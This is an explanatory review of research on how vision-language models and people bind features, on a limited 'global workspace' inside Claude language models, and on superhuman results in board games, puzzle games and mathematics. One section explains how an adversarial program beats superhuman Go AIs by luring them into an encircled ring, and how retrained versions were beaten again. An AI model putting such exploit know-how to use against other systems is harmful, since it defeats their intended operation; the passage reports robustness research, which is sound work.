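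Campbell and colleagues also split some pictures into parts and showed the parts one after another. GPT-4v then listed the objects' features correctly 100% of the time, up from 85%. But on a visual analogy task, splitting the pictures raised Gemini Ultra 1.5's accuracy only from 56% to 60%. Gemini had listed all the features correctly even when shown the whole picture, so its trouble with analogies must have had another cause.

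In *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025) compared models with 90 people on similar search tasks. People saw each picture for a limited time, for example 1.5 seconds. Both had to say which quarter of the picture contained a target, such as a 2, among distractors, such as 5s. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the target had its own colour, regardless of the number of distractors, but otherwise its accuracy fell as distractors were added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed a less human-like pattern, and Llama 3.2 90B did poorly throughout.

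People with more time could have searched item by item, so these results compare models with people in a hurry. Campbell and colleagues' counting test gave the models more help by telling them to describe each object before giving the total, but this was evidently not enough to prevent mistakes.

### How models find an object's features

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) examined how Qwen2-VL-7B keeps track of which features belong to which object. They gave the model a picture of several coloured shapes and a caption that covered all but one, and the model had to describe the remaining shape. Activity in the model's middle layers indicated where that shape was, and activity in later layers indicated its colour and form. The model seemed to locate the object first and then use the location to retrieve its features.

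To test this, the researchers swapped the model's internal location signals for two objects and asked for the colour of one shape. In the layers that retrieve features, the swap made the model give the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair.

The location signal was weaker when objects shared many features. With 16 objects, the model described the missing one correctly 79% of the time when the picture had varied colours and shapes, but 59% of the time when it combined only four colours and four shapes. Replacing the weak signal with the average signal for the same location in varied pictures raised accuracy from 59% to 70%. With nine objects, it raised accuracy from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for varied pictures. This shows that a weak location signal causes some of the errors, although the procedure also gave the model the correct location. Assouel and colleagues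 do not know why the signal weakens.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by comparing its activity for single coloured letters. The activity for a red L should partly resemble that for both a red T and a green L if the model builds its representations from shared parts, but should resemble neither if each combination has its own code. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

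The researchers then had the model search among 50 objects. It paid more attention to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape than to those that shared neither. The attention formula shows why this could happen. Suppose each matching feature adds 3 points to an object's match score. If 33 distractors share one feature with the target and 16 share none, the target gets

e⁶ / (e⁶ + 33e³ + 16) ≈ 37% of the attention

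If each combination had its own code, so that none of the 49 distractors matched at all, the target would get 89%.

These results make interference from overlapping representations a plausible cause of the errors. To confirm it, researchers would have to remove the overlap without changing anything else and check whether the errors disappear.

### One object at a time

Haputhanthri and colleagues also trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point to each object before answering, by writing its coordinates, shape and colour. They trained another version to answer directly.

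Both versions trained on 2,000 search pictures, each with at most one target. They then almost always found a single target, even when its combination of colour and letter had never been a target in training. Only the pointing version still did well when a picture had several targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut that worked only on pictures like those in training. In counting, both versions trained on pictures with up to ten objects. With 11 to 15 objects, the direct version's accuracy fell to zero, while the pointing version still did well.

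Models did worse if they wrote dots instead of coordinates, or gave each object's description before its coordinates. This may explain why just describing the objects did not fix the models' errors in Campbell and colleagues' counting test.

Pointing also increased the model's internal attention to the target and greatly reduced its attention to distractors. The researchers then tested Molmo-7B, which its developers had already trained to point. When they replaced its attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. The coordinates therefore depended on an internal search that moved from object to object, somewhat as human attention does.

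Both versions struggled with photographs of real scenes, although pointing still helped with larger counts. The training used computer-generated examples of correct pointing, which would be hard to produce for every kind of visual task.

### The price of reusable representations

Sebastian Musslick, Jonathan Cohen and colleagues have proposed that brains and artificial neural networks face the same trade-off. Suppose a network must name the shapes on the left and right of a screen. If both tasks use the same units, the network has to learn each new shape only once. But if it does both tasks at the same time, the two shapes activate the same units and can get mixed up. Separate units would prevent this, but the network would have to learn every shape twice.

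*Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between learning quickly and doing several things at once. Shared representations also help a system generalise, and networks tend to develop them when tasks have a common structure. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found in experiments that deep networks learned faster with shared representations but were worse at multitasking.

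If the theory is right, illusory conjunctions are a side effect of a useful ability to reuse the same representations of features for different objects. Campbell and colleagues treat the models' binding errors as evidence that the models have such reusable representations, because a model with a separate code for each combination of features would have no separate features to mix up.

Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, turned a related trade-off into formulas. Imagine a system that sees two random colours and then a third, called the probe. In the identification task, the probe is identical to one of the two colours, and the system must say which. In the generalisation task, the probe is random, and the system must say which colour is closer to it. The system treats colours as similar if they are within a certain distance of each other and cannot compare them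 more finely than that. Let *b* be the share of all colours within that distance of a typical colour. If the colours are spread evenly,

chance of correct identification = 1 − b/2

chance of correct generalisation = 1/2 + b − b²

The first formula holds because the wrong colour also looks similar to the probe with probability *b*, and the system then has to guess. In the second task, the system can determine the answer only if exactly one of the two colours looks similar to the probe, which happens with probability 2*b*(1 − *b*), and otherwise it guesses. With *b* = 0.1, the system identifies correctly 95% of the time but generalises correctly only 59% of the time. With *b* = 0.5, both figures are 75%. Raising *b* further lowers both.

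Identification gets harder with more items. For *n* colours,

chance of correct identification = (1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

With *b* = 0.5, this falls from 75% for two colours to 47% for four and 25% for eight. Nurisso and colleagues argue that this explains why people and large models both have trouble with many objects at once, and that the limit applies to systems of any size.

An image network trained to give more weight to how closely bird species are related became worse at telling the species apart. Language models were less accurate at judging which of two birth years was closer to a third when the third was far from both, as expected if the models compare distant years only roughly.

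### Whether the trade-off fixes a ceiling

The formulas give different limits for different systems. Nurisso and colleagues also worked out a version in which similarity fades gradually with distance. With colours arranged in a circle and *b* = 0.5, this system would identify correctly about 85% of the time and generalise correctly about 80% of the time. Both figures are higher than the 75% that the all-or-nothing system achieves. With unlimited precision, a system could be almost perfect at both tasks.

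Greater precision also helps in the search example. If each matching feature added 6 points instead of 3, the target would get 92% of the attention even with shared codes. Larger or better-trained networks might improve in this way, but neither the theory nor these experiments establish how much size alone helps. In Huang and colleagues' tests of an image network called CLIP, a version that took larger pictures captured more of the binding information than one that took smaller pictures (56.4% versus 47.7% on one set of coloured shapes).

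A more basic problem with using the formulas to explain illusory conjunctions is that, as Nurisso and colleagues acknowledge, their theory assumes representations are not built from reusable parts. It treats each item as a single point, so it cannot describe a red square as a combination of "red" and "square". The theory supports the general idea that similar codes interfere, but it would need an extension to cover binding errors.

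In the theory, taking items one at a time avoids the limit, because with *n* = 1 the formula gives perfect identification for any *b*. The pointing model likewise made far fewer binding errors and still generalised. This approach takes longer, since a model that points to 50 objects has to write 50 entries. Searching item by item also takes people more time.

Models can also avoid binding errors by using separate codes. Campbell and colleagues warned that training models on multi-object tasks might remove the errors only by making the models worse at generalising. Burden and colleagues found some generalisation after such training. They trained GPT-4o on up to 1,000 pictures of 2s and 5s, with at most 49 distractors. It improved even on pictures with 50 to 99 distractors, and also became better at finding a T among Ls. It did not improve when it had to combine shape with colour, and more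 distractors still made the search harder. For multitasking, the 2020 experiments with deep networks suggest the easier solution of running a separate copy of the network for each task, which people can't do with their brains.

Hurried people and models that answer directly fail in similar ways, and both do better when they take objects one at a time. This makes a common cause more likely, although the evidence about people is again less direct. Burden and colleagues cite studies in which people who searched for the same combinations of features over many sessions came to see each combination more as a single unit and found it more easily. The theory of overlapping representations would predict this improvement if practice gives those combinations their own codes.

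## A limited workspace inside a language model

Someone looking for a green L among red Ls and green Ts has to check the letters one at a time. According to global workspace theory, conscious thought in general has a similar bottleneck, even though the brain does many other things at once. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that its Claude language models contain something like this workspace, also with limited capacity. If people and models both reason through a narrow workspace, they might share a limit that affects nearly every difficult task.

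### One thing at a time

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. In his account, the brain has many specialised systems, such as those for recognising faces or keeping balance, that mostly work in parallel and without awareness. The global workspace is a limited store whose contents are available to all of them. Someone who becomes aware of a smell of gas, for example, can mention it, open a window and try to remember whether the stove is on.

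Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), describe how nerve cells might do this, using a version of the theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux. Cells with long fibres, which are most common in the frontal and parietal areas and parts of the temporal lobe, amplify one pattern of activity and spread it across the cortex. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, activity either dies away or surges across much of the brain. When it surges, which is called ignition, the person becomes aware of the picture. A picture at the edge of visibility causes ignition on some trials and not on others, with few intermediate responses.

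In this theory, the workspace can hold only one thing at a time, fewer than the four or so items that people can hold in working memory. Dehaene and Naccache think this limit explains both inattentional blindness and the psychological refractory period. In a well-known example of inattentional blindness, people counting the passes in a basketball video often fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The refractory period appears when someone has to press one key for a tone and another for a letter. If the letter comes right after the tone, the response to the letter can be hundreds of milliseconds late, as if the two tasks had to be handled one at a time. Psychologists have rival theories of consciousness, so these effects are better established than the workspace itself.

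### Words that a model is ready to say

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, therefore looked for patterns of activity that Claude could put into words if the occasion arose. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from the list of numbers *h* that a layer holds at one position in a text. A slight change to those numbers alters the final layer's numbers at that position and at later ones, which changes the words the model is likely to write. A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each final number responds to each earlier one. The researchers computed

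J = average of ∂h(final layer, same or later position) / ∂h(this layer, this position)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by *J*, and then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words, gives a ranked list of words.

Averaging is necessary because the same activity has different effects in different texts. In a question about the legs of an animal that spins webs, activity that represents "spider" makes the model more likely to write "8". In a story about an attic, it might make "dusty" more likely. Averaging over a thousand texts mostly cancels out such effects and leaves the one that many texts share, which is that "spider" activity makes the model more likely to write "spider".

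The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activity that a few of these word patterns can account for. It often contains words that the model never writes. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence.

To test whether these patterns affect the model's answers, the researchers also swapped them. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered that the web-spinning animal has 6 legs. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this one, swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The J-space also seems to matter far more than its size suggests. When the researchers split a concept's activity into parts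 inside and outside the J-space, the inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance. Yet swapping that part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the outside part.

The theory also predicts that a workspace makes its contents available for many uses. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials overall, including 42 of 48 with countries but none of 48 with numbers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that the lens finds the wrong patterns for them. The evidence for a widely shared workspace is therefore good for some kinds of content and weak for others.

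### How much the workspace holds

The J-space has workspace-like contents only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. To estimate how many word patterns are active at once, the researchers rebuilt the activity at each position from word patterns, adding them until another improved the match no more than a random pattern would. This typically took about 25 patterns, which together never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activity.

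Several of the 25 patterns can belong to the same thought, though. When the model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". To count separate items, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words. At each comma, they counted how many of the list words ranked in the lens's top 25 in at least one of the middle layers.

When the model read a list of unrelated words, its workspace held only about six of those it had already read at a time, however long the list became, and earlier words dropped out. A single layer held only one or two.

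In lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read only the first few. It can't have been remembering words it hadn't read, so it was probably representing the category through its members. When a list changed from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category disappeared within a few words of the start of the next. Within a block, words often stayed long after the model had read them, so the change of topic must have cleared them, rather than the passage of time.

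A word that leaves the J-space is still in the model's input, and attention can retrieve it along with the activity computed when the model processed it. The six-word limit therefore applies to what is active at one point in the text, not to what the model can retrieve. The number also depends on counting only the top 25, so its closeness to estimates of human working memory means little.

The lens may distort the count too. It has a pattern only for words that are single tokens, so for "photosynthesis" it shows the fragment "phot". It also can't show binding, such as which of two shapes is red, although the model may track that in a way the lens doesn't detect.

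### Two tasks at once

In the closest comparison with the human bottleneck, the model was asked to think about two topics, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, while copying a sentence. It could evidently hold both at once. When one topic was in the lens's top ten at a token, the other was there too 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if the two were independent.

In another version, the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2. Fruit words and the answer to the sum shared a token only 9% of the time, compared with the 29% expected by chance. In the researchers' example, they appeared at different parts of the sentence. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the sentence in 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, but in 72% when the model also had to think about fruit.

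This looks somewhat like people putting one task on hold while they deal with another. But psychologists usually measure delays or mistakes in what people do, whereas the researchers measured whether the answer appeared in the J-space, not whether the model could give it afterwards. For a fairer comparison, researchers could ask the model for the answer after it finishes copying, and also test harder sums and more topics.

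### What fails when the workspace is suppressed

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten strongest word patterns at every position across a band of layers. They left alone any word that was among the model's ten likeliest next words, because they wanted to disrupt its reasoning rather than its ability to write the answer. Across a range of tasks, Sonnet 4.5 either did about as well as before or fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5:

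| Little or no change | Fell well below the smaller model |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Questions with an unstated middle step |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Answering trivia questions without options |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Translating and summarising |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets |

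Some of these failures could be due to the length of the output. A sonnet takes many tokens, so slight damage at each one could add up, while a multiple-choice answer takes only one. Questions with an unstated middle step also have very short answers, yet accuracy on them fell to near zero with the heaviest suppression, so those failures are better evidence that the model needs the J-space for reasoning.

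The researchers describe the tasks that survive as automatic, like the things people do without thinking. They admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggest that automatic tasks could be defined as those that don't. Automatic tasks would then survive by definition, so their survival would not be a discovery.

A different experiment avoids this problem by using the same information for several tasks. Researchers gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and "Victor Hugo" instead of "Gabriel García Márquez" when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. The model must have represented the correct language somewhere outside the J-space,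 and used the J-space only when it had to name the language or reason about it.

Information can also enter the J-space when a task requires it. To break lines in the right place, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. The lens showed no count while the model was only continuing a text, and swapping numbers in the J-space did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping them changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. People can similarly start paying attention to their breathing when someone asks about it.

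### Where the brain's workspace differs

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery "a landmark in consciousness research". They see several parallels with the human workspace: the model can report what is in its workspace, use it for flexible reasoning, make it available to many parts of the network and hold only a limited amount at once. They know the subject as well as anyone, but they have a stake in the result because it supports their own theory. They also exchanged ideas with the Anthropic team while it was working on the paper, and some later experiments followed their suggestions.

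Dehaene and Naccache still consider several differences important. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between areas of the cortex and with the thalamus, while a transformer has no loops within a single pass. They acknowledge that successive layers might do some of the same work, and that a model can read its own output as it writes. But if the human bottleneck exists because loops amplify one pattern and suppress its rivals, the model's limit must have another cause. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified what lets a concept into the J-space, so that cause is still unknown.

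Dehaene and Naccache also thought Gurnee and colleagues had not fully shown ignition, the all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. The researchers responded by blending the input codes of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about the start of the workspace layers, it usually settled close to one country or the other, even when the blend was as ambiguous as possible.

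This is good evidence of a sharp choice between two strong alternatives. But Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a slightly different test, such as showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast to see whether the image's contents suddenly enter the J-space. A sharp choice between France and Spain does not rule out faint signals entering gradually. Activity outside the J-space also settled on one country, though somewhat later and less sharply.

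Dehaene and Naccache first thought a capacity of 25 active concepts was high compared with human working memory, which they put at three or four items. They suspected that many of the 25 were facets of a single idea, and the list experiments later supported this. Even so, they concluded that it is unclear whether the model's limits resemble those of the human workspace.

### Tests borrowed from brain research

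Dehaene and Naccache would like to give models the tests that researchers use to study consciousness in people. In the local-global test, a person repeatedly hears a sequence such as AAAAB. The final B breaks the run of As but fits the larger pattern, so AAAAA should eventually be surprising. The brain can respond to the change from A to B even in sleep or coma, but Dehaene and Naccache hold that detecting a break in the larger pattern requires consciousness. If the J-space is a similar workspace, suppressing it should impair only the detection of the larger pattern.

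Another test is based on trace conditioning, in which a person or an animal learns that one event predicts another after a short gap. People can learn that a tone predicts a puff of air without being aware of the link if the two overlap, but they apparently need to be aware of it if a second or two separates them. To test Claude, the Anthropic team wrote sequences in which the first word determined the last, with a varying number of words between them. For example, a sequence that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when the gap was longer, but not when there was no gap.

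Gurnee and colleagues also adapted a test of whether someone can avoid an obvious answer. The model read a sentence describing a country with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either that country or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name the country described, but made it roughly five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. People likewise seem to need awareness of an obvious answer to deliberately avoid giving it.

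Such tests can show whether the J-space does the same jobs as the human workspace. They provide much less evidence about whether it has the same capacity, since two systems can do the same jobs with different capacities.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Anthropic studied its own models, whose connection strengths are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude without the company's help. Anthropic invited outside comment, and *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes contributions from Dehaene and Naccache; Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious; and Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models. Nanda's commentary includes an independent replication of some of the findings on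 an open-weight model, whose connection strengths anyone can download.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, links to the code and to a demonstration on open-weight models. Tests on other developers' models are especially important for the capacity results, because a limit found only in Claude might come from Anthropic's training. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the workspace changes with model size. If larger models can keep more unrelated items active at once, the limit of six could be temporary.

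Neither the paper nor the summary takes a position on whether Claude has experiences. Suppressing the J-space made Claude describe both its own experience and other people's in flatter, more mechanical language. The result is therefore evidence about how the model produces such language, not about whether it feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to dissolve once scientists fully explain how conscious information is processed, though many philosophers would dispute this. The workspace could limit what a model can do whether or not the model has experiences.

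### Thousands of steps and many copies

These capacity limits apply to one position in a text during one pass through the network, which also has a limited number of layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps, the lens ranked 21 first about 71% of the way through the layers, then 42 a little later, and 49 only near the end. A much longer calculation might run out of layers unless the model writes down intermediate results such as 21 along the way.

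Suppressing the J-space hurt the model's performance on school math problems much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written steps replaced some of what the model would otherwise have had to hold in the workspace.

Written text carries far less information than the activity inside the network, though. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most about 17 bits. Attention also lets later positions use earlier activity, but a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as written text. People can continue a thought without putting it into words, so the model may be more limited in this respect.

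A system with a very small workspace can still carry out long procedures, as a Turing machine does while reading only one symbol at a time. But a small workspace can make a task slower, and it makes good notes more important.

Running many copies of a model helps in another way, since each copy has its own workspace. Suppose a discovery depends on noticing a connection between two of 1,000 facts. The copies could divide the 499,500 possible pairs among themselves and check every one. A group of people could do the same, but much more slowly.

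Copies would help less if the discovery required seeing ten unrelated facts together. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten facts from 1,000, far too many to check one by one. A workspace with room for only six facts might never contain the right ten at once, no matter how many copies there were. The copies would need hints from smaller groups of facts, or a way to combine several facts into one idea, as people do when they group letters into familiar abbreviations.

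## Games and mathematics beyond human level

A network that outperforms every person at a task cannot share whatever limit holds people back there. It may still have other limits, including some that people lack. People might also reach the same level with more time, more helpers or better tools, in which case the limit applies only to a person working alone.

### Self-play in board games

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching enormous numbers of positions and judging them by rules that people had written. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, needed no handwritten rules for judging positions and no records of human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these outputs to decide which lines of play to examine, and it usually picks a better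 move than the network's first guess. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way, and training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, reports that AlphaZero used one design to become stronger than the best earlier programs at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Programs had already beaten human champions at these games. AlphaZero's network was convolutional and so resembled the visual cortex, but this resemblance evidently did not limit it to human strength.

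AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The rival program Stockfish examined 70 million, almost 900 times as many, so AlphaZero must have been much better at choosing what to examine. But no person can examine even a hundred positions a second, or play the millions of games that AlphaZero played in training. AlphaZero's strength therefore shows that a machine with enough computation and experience can surpass the best human players, but not how well people could play with the same advantages or whether they could learn its ideas. Researchers have tried to teach those ideas to grandmasters.

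### A trick that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play, as AlphaZero did, and it normally beats the best human players easily. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a second program trained only to beat KataGo. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The attacking program lets KataGo build a large ring of stones around a few of the attacker's own, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move.

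One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the trick and used it without computer help to convincingly beat several superhuman Go programs, so the weakness is not limited to KataGo.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes how attackers then found new versions of the attack. One attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. After KataGo had further training, another won 56% against the May 2024 version, which examined about 65,000 positions per move. The original attack had won more often than either, so the training did make attacks harder. The researchers also tried a different network design, but new attackers beat that too.

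The researchers say a human can easily handle the positions where KataGo goes wrong. People also fall for traps, but someone who had lost a ring of stones once would probably watch for the same trap in the next game. Even after many examples, KataGo did not learn the general lesson. It plays much better than any person in ordinary games but worse in these, so average strength is a poor guide to a network's limits.

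### Puzzle games that people find easy

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. A player has to work out the rules by acting and seeing what happens. People can solve every game, so the collection tests for limits that networks have and people don't.

The results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes each screen to a model, keeps its notes and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the organisation's Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with another harness that managed its memory differently. It also reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did on average, apparently with this second harness.

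OpenAI had noticed the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and shortening that reasoning when it got too long. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings. OpenAI has an interest in reporting higher scores, but the comparison with people supports its point. People remember what happened a minute ago and why they tried it, so a model that loses its reasoning between moves is more like a person who has to play from brief notes. Part of the gap between models and people therefore came from the conditions of the test.

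Even so, a perfect score would cover only small, closed worlds where the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize itself says that solving all the games would not show that a system has general intelligence.

### Research mathematics in late 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose writers already know the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%, in 2025. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6%. These results call for caution, partly because OpenAI, which paid for the collection, had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions in 2025. The problems also come from many fields, and hardly any mathematician could solve them all, but at least one person could solve each of them. A perfect score would therefore exceed what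 individuals can do, but not what mathematicians can do together.

Open problems are a better test of that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of which were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them because a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and a limit of 72 hours. It has no internet connection, but it can search 476,000 mathematics papers written up to 2022. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

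By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. This count includes solutions from any source, so it is not a score for any model. Many of the solutions came from a large OpenAI release that did not follow the test's budget. Bloom estimates that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this difficulty.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid service.

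Checking has gone more slowly. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and it corrected 14 more. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, and Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave the same figure in late November. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, perhaps serious ones. OpenAI says nearly every paper came from one prompt to one program. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland calls such claims unverified until others can run the model.

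A Lean proof can also mislead readers. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow equations. A team at Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the written paper contain different arguments, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). The team's leader thinks the code does solve the problem, but people who study the paper to understand the code are reading a different proof.

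The same article describes three claims that OpenAI made on 26 October. One concerns the Yang–Mills theory in physics, and OpenAI has not released its proof. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how quickly the time needed to solve certain hard problems must grow as the problems get larger. If experts confirm the disproof, some limits on what people and machines can feasibly compute are looser than specialists thought, but it would not provide a polynomial-time method for NP-hard problems.

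The most thoroughly checked of the famous results is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct. Several independent programs had checked the proof. Two other tools confirmed that it proved the actual hypothesis rather than a statement that only resembled it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

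### One mathematician and all of humanity

A problem can stay open for a long time without being beyond human ability. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, longer than the 167 years that the Riemann Hypothesis had been open. Problems can also stay open because few people have worked on them, which is probably true of some of Erdős's.

The new proof also depended on people. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The result is therefore better evidence of what a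 mathematician and a model can do together than of what either could have done alone.

Many of the human limits that machines have passed are limits of time. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is 880,000 hours of work, or about 440 years for one person working full-time. An agent may get more or less done in an hour than a mathematician, but the total is clearly more hours than one person could work in a career, though a whole profession could work that many.

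A proof's length alone does not put it beyond people either. Someone who read a line of the Riemann proof every five seconds, eight hours a day, would finish in about eight years, and 3,000 people could divide the lines and finish in a day. They could check each step this way without understanding the argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the path from the announcement to human understanding will be "arduous", but it doesn't suggest that people cannot understand the proof.

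In chess, too, nobody knows how well a team of grandmasters could do against AlphaZero with months to think about each move. To show that humanity could not reach a result, someone would have to explain what would stop a large group of people with paper, computers and plenty of time. None of the results from 2026 includes such an explanation.

### Whether human text sets a ceiling

According to an old argument, training data prevents language models from going far beyond people. A model learns to predict what people write, and people make mistakes, so a model that learned perfectly would make the same mistakes.

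Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this argument into a theorem. Suppose *k* experts answer the same questions equally often, and a model learns exactly how likely each answer is. The model then behaves like an expert picked at random for each question, and therefore

model's average score = (sum of the experts' average scores) / k ≤ best expert's average score

So a perfect imitator cannot beat the best expert. But a program that runs a model does not have to pick answers as often as people gave them. It can favour the likeliest ones by lowering a setting called the temperature, τ. In the usual form, an answer to which the model gives probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to

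p^(1/τ)

If one chess move has probability 0.6 and the only alternative has probability 0.4, then at a temperature of 0.1 the program chooses the likelier move 98% of the time. At very low temperatures, it nearly always picks the move that most players would pick, which amounts to a majority vote.

Voting helps when people make different mistakes. Suppose five players must choose between two moves, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

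| Players who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6% |
| 4 | 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9% |
| 5 | 0.6⁵ = 7.8% |
| At least 3 | 68.3% |

The vote beats every one of the voters, and with 101 such players it would be right about 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with transformers that learned chess from the written moves of games on the website Lichess, without being told the rules. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at about 1500. A player rated 500 points above an opponent is expected to score roughly 95% against them, so the first model was far better than anyone it had learned from. Most of its advantage came from a small share of positions, probably ones in which one weak player might blunder but most would not.

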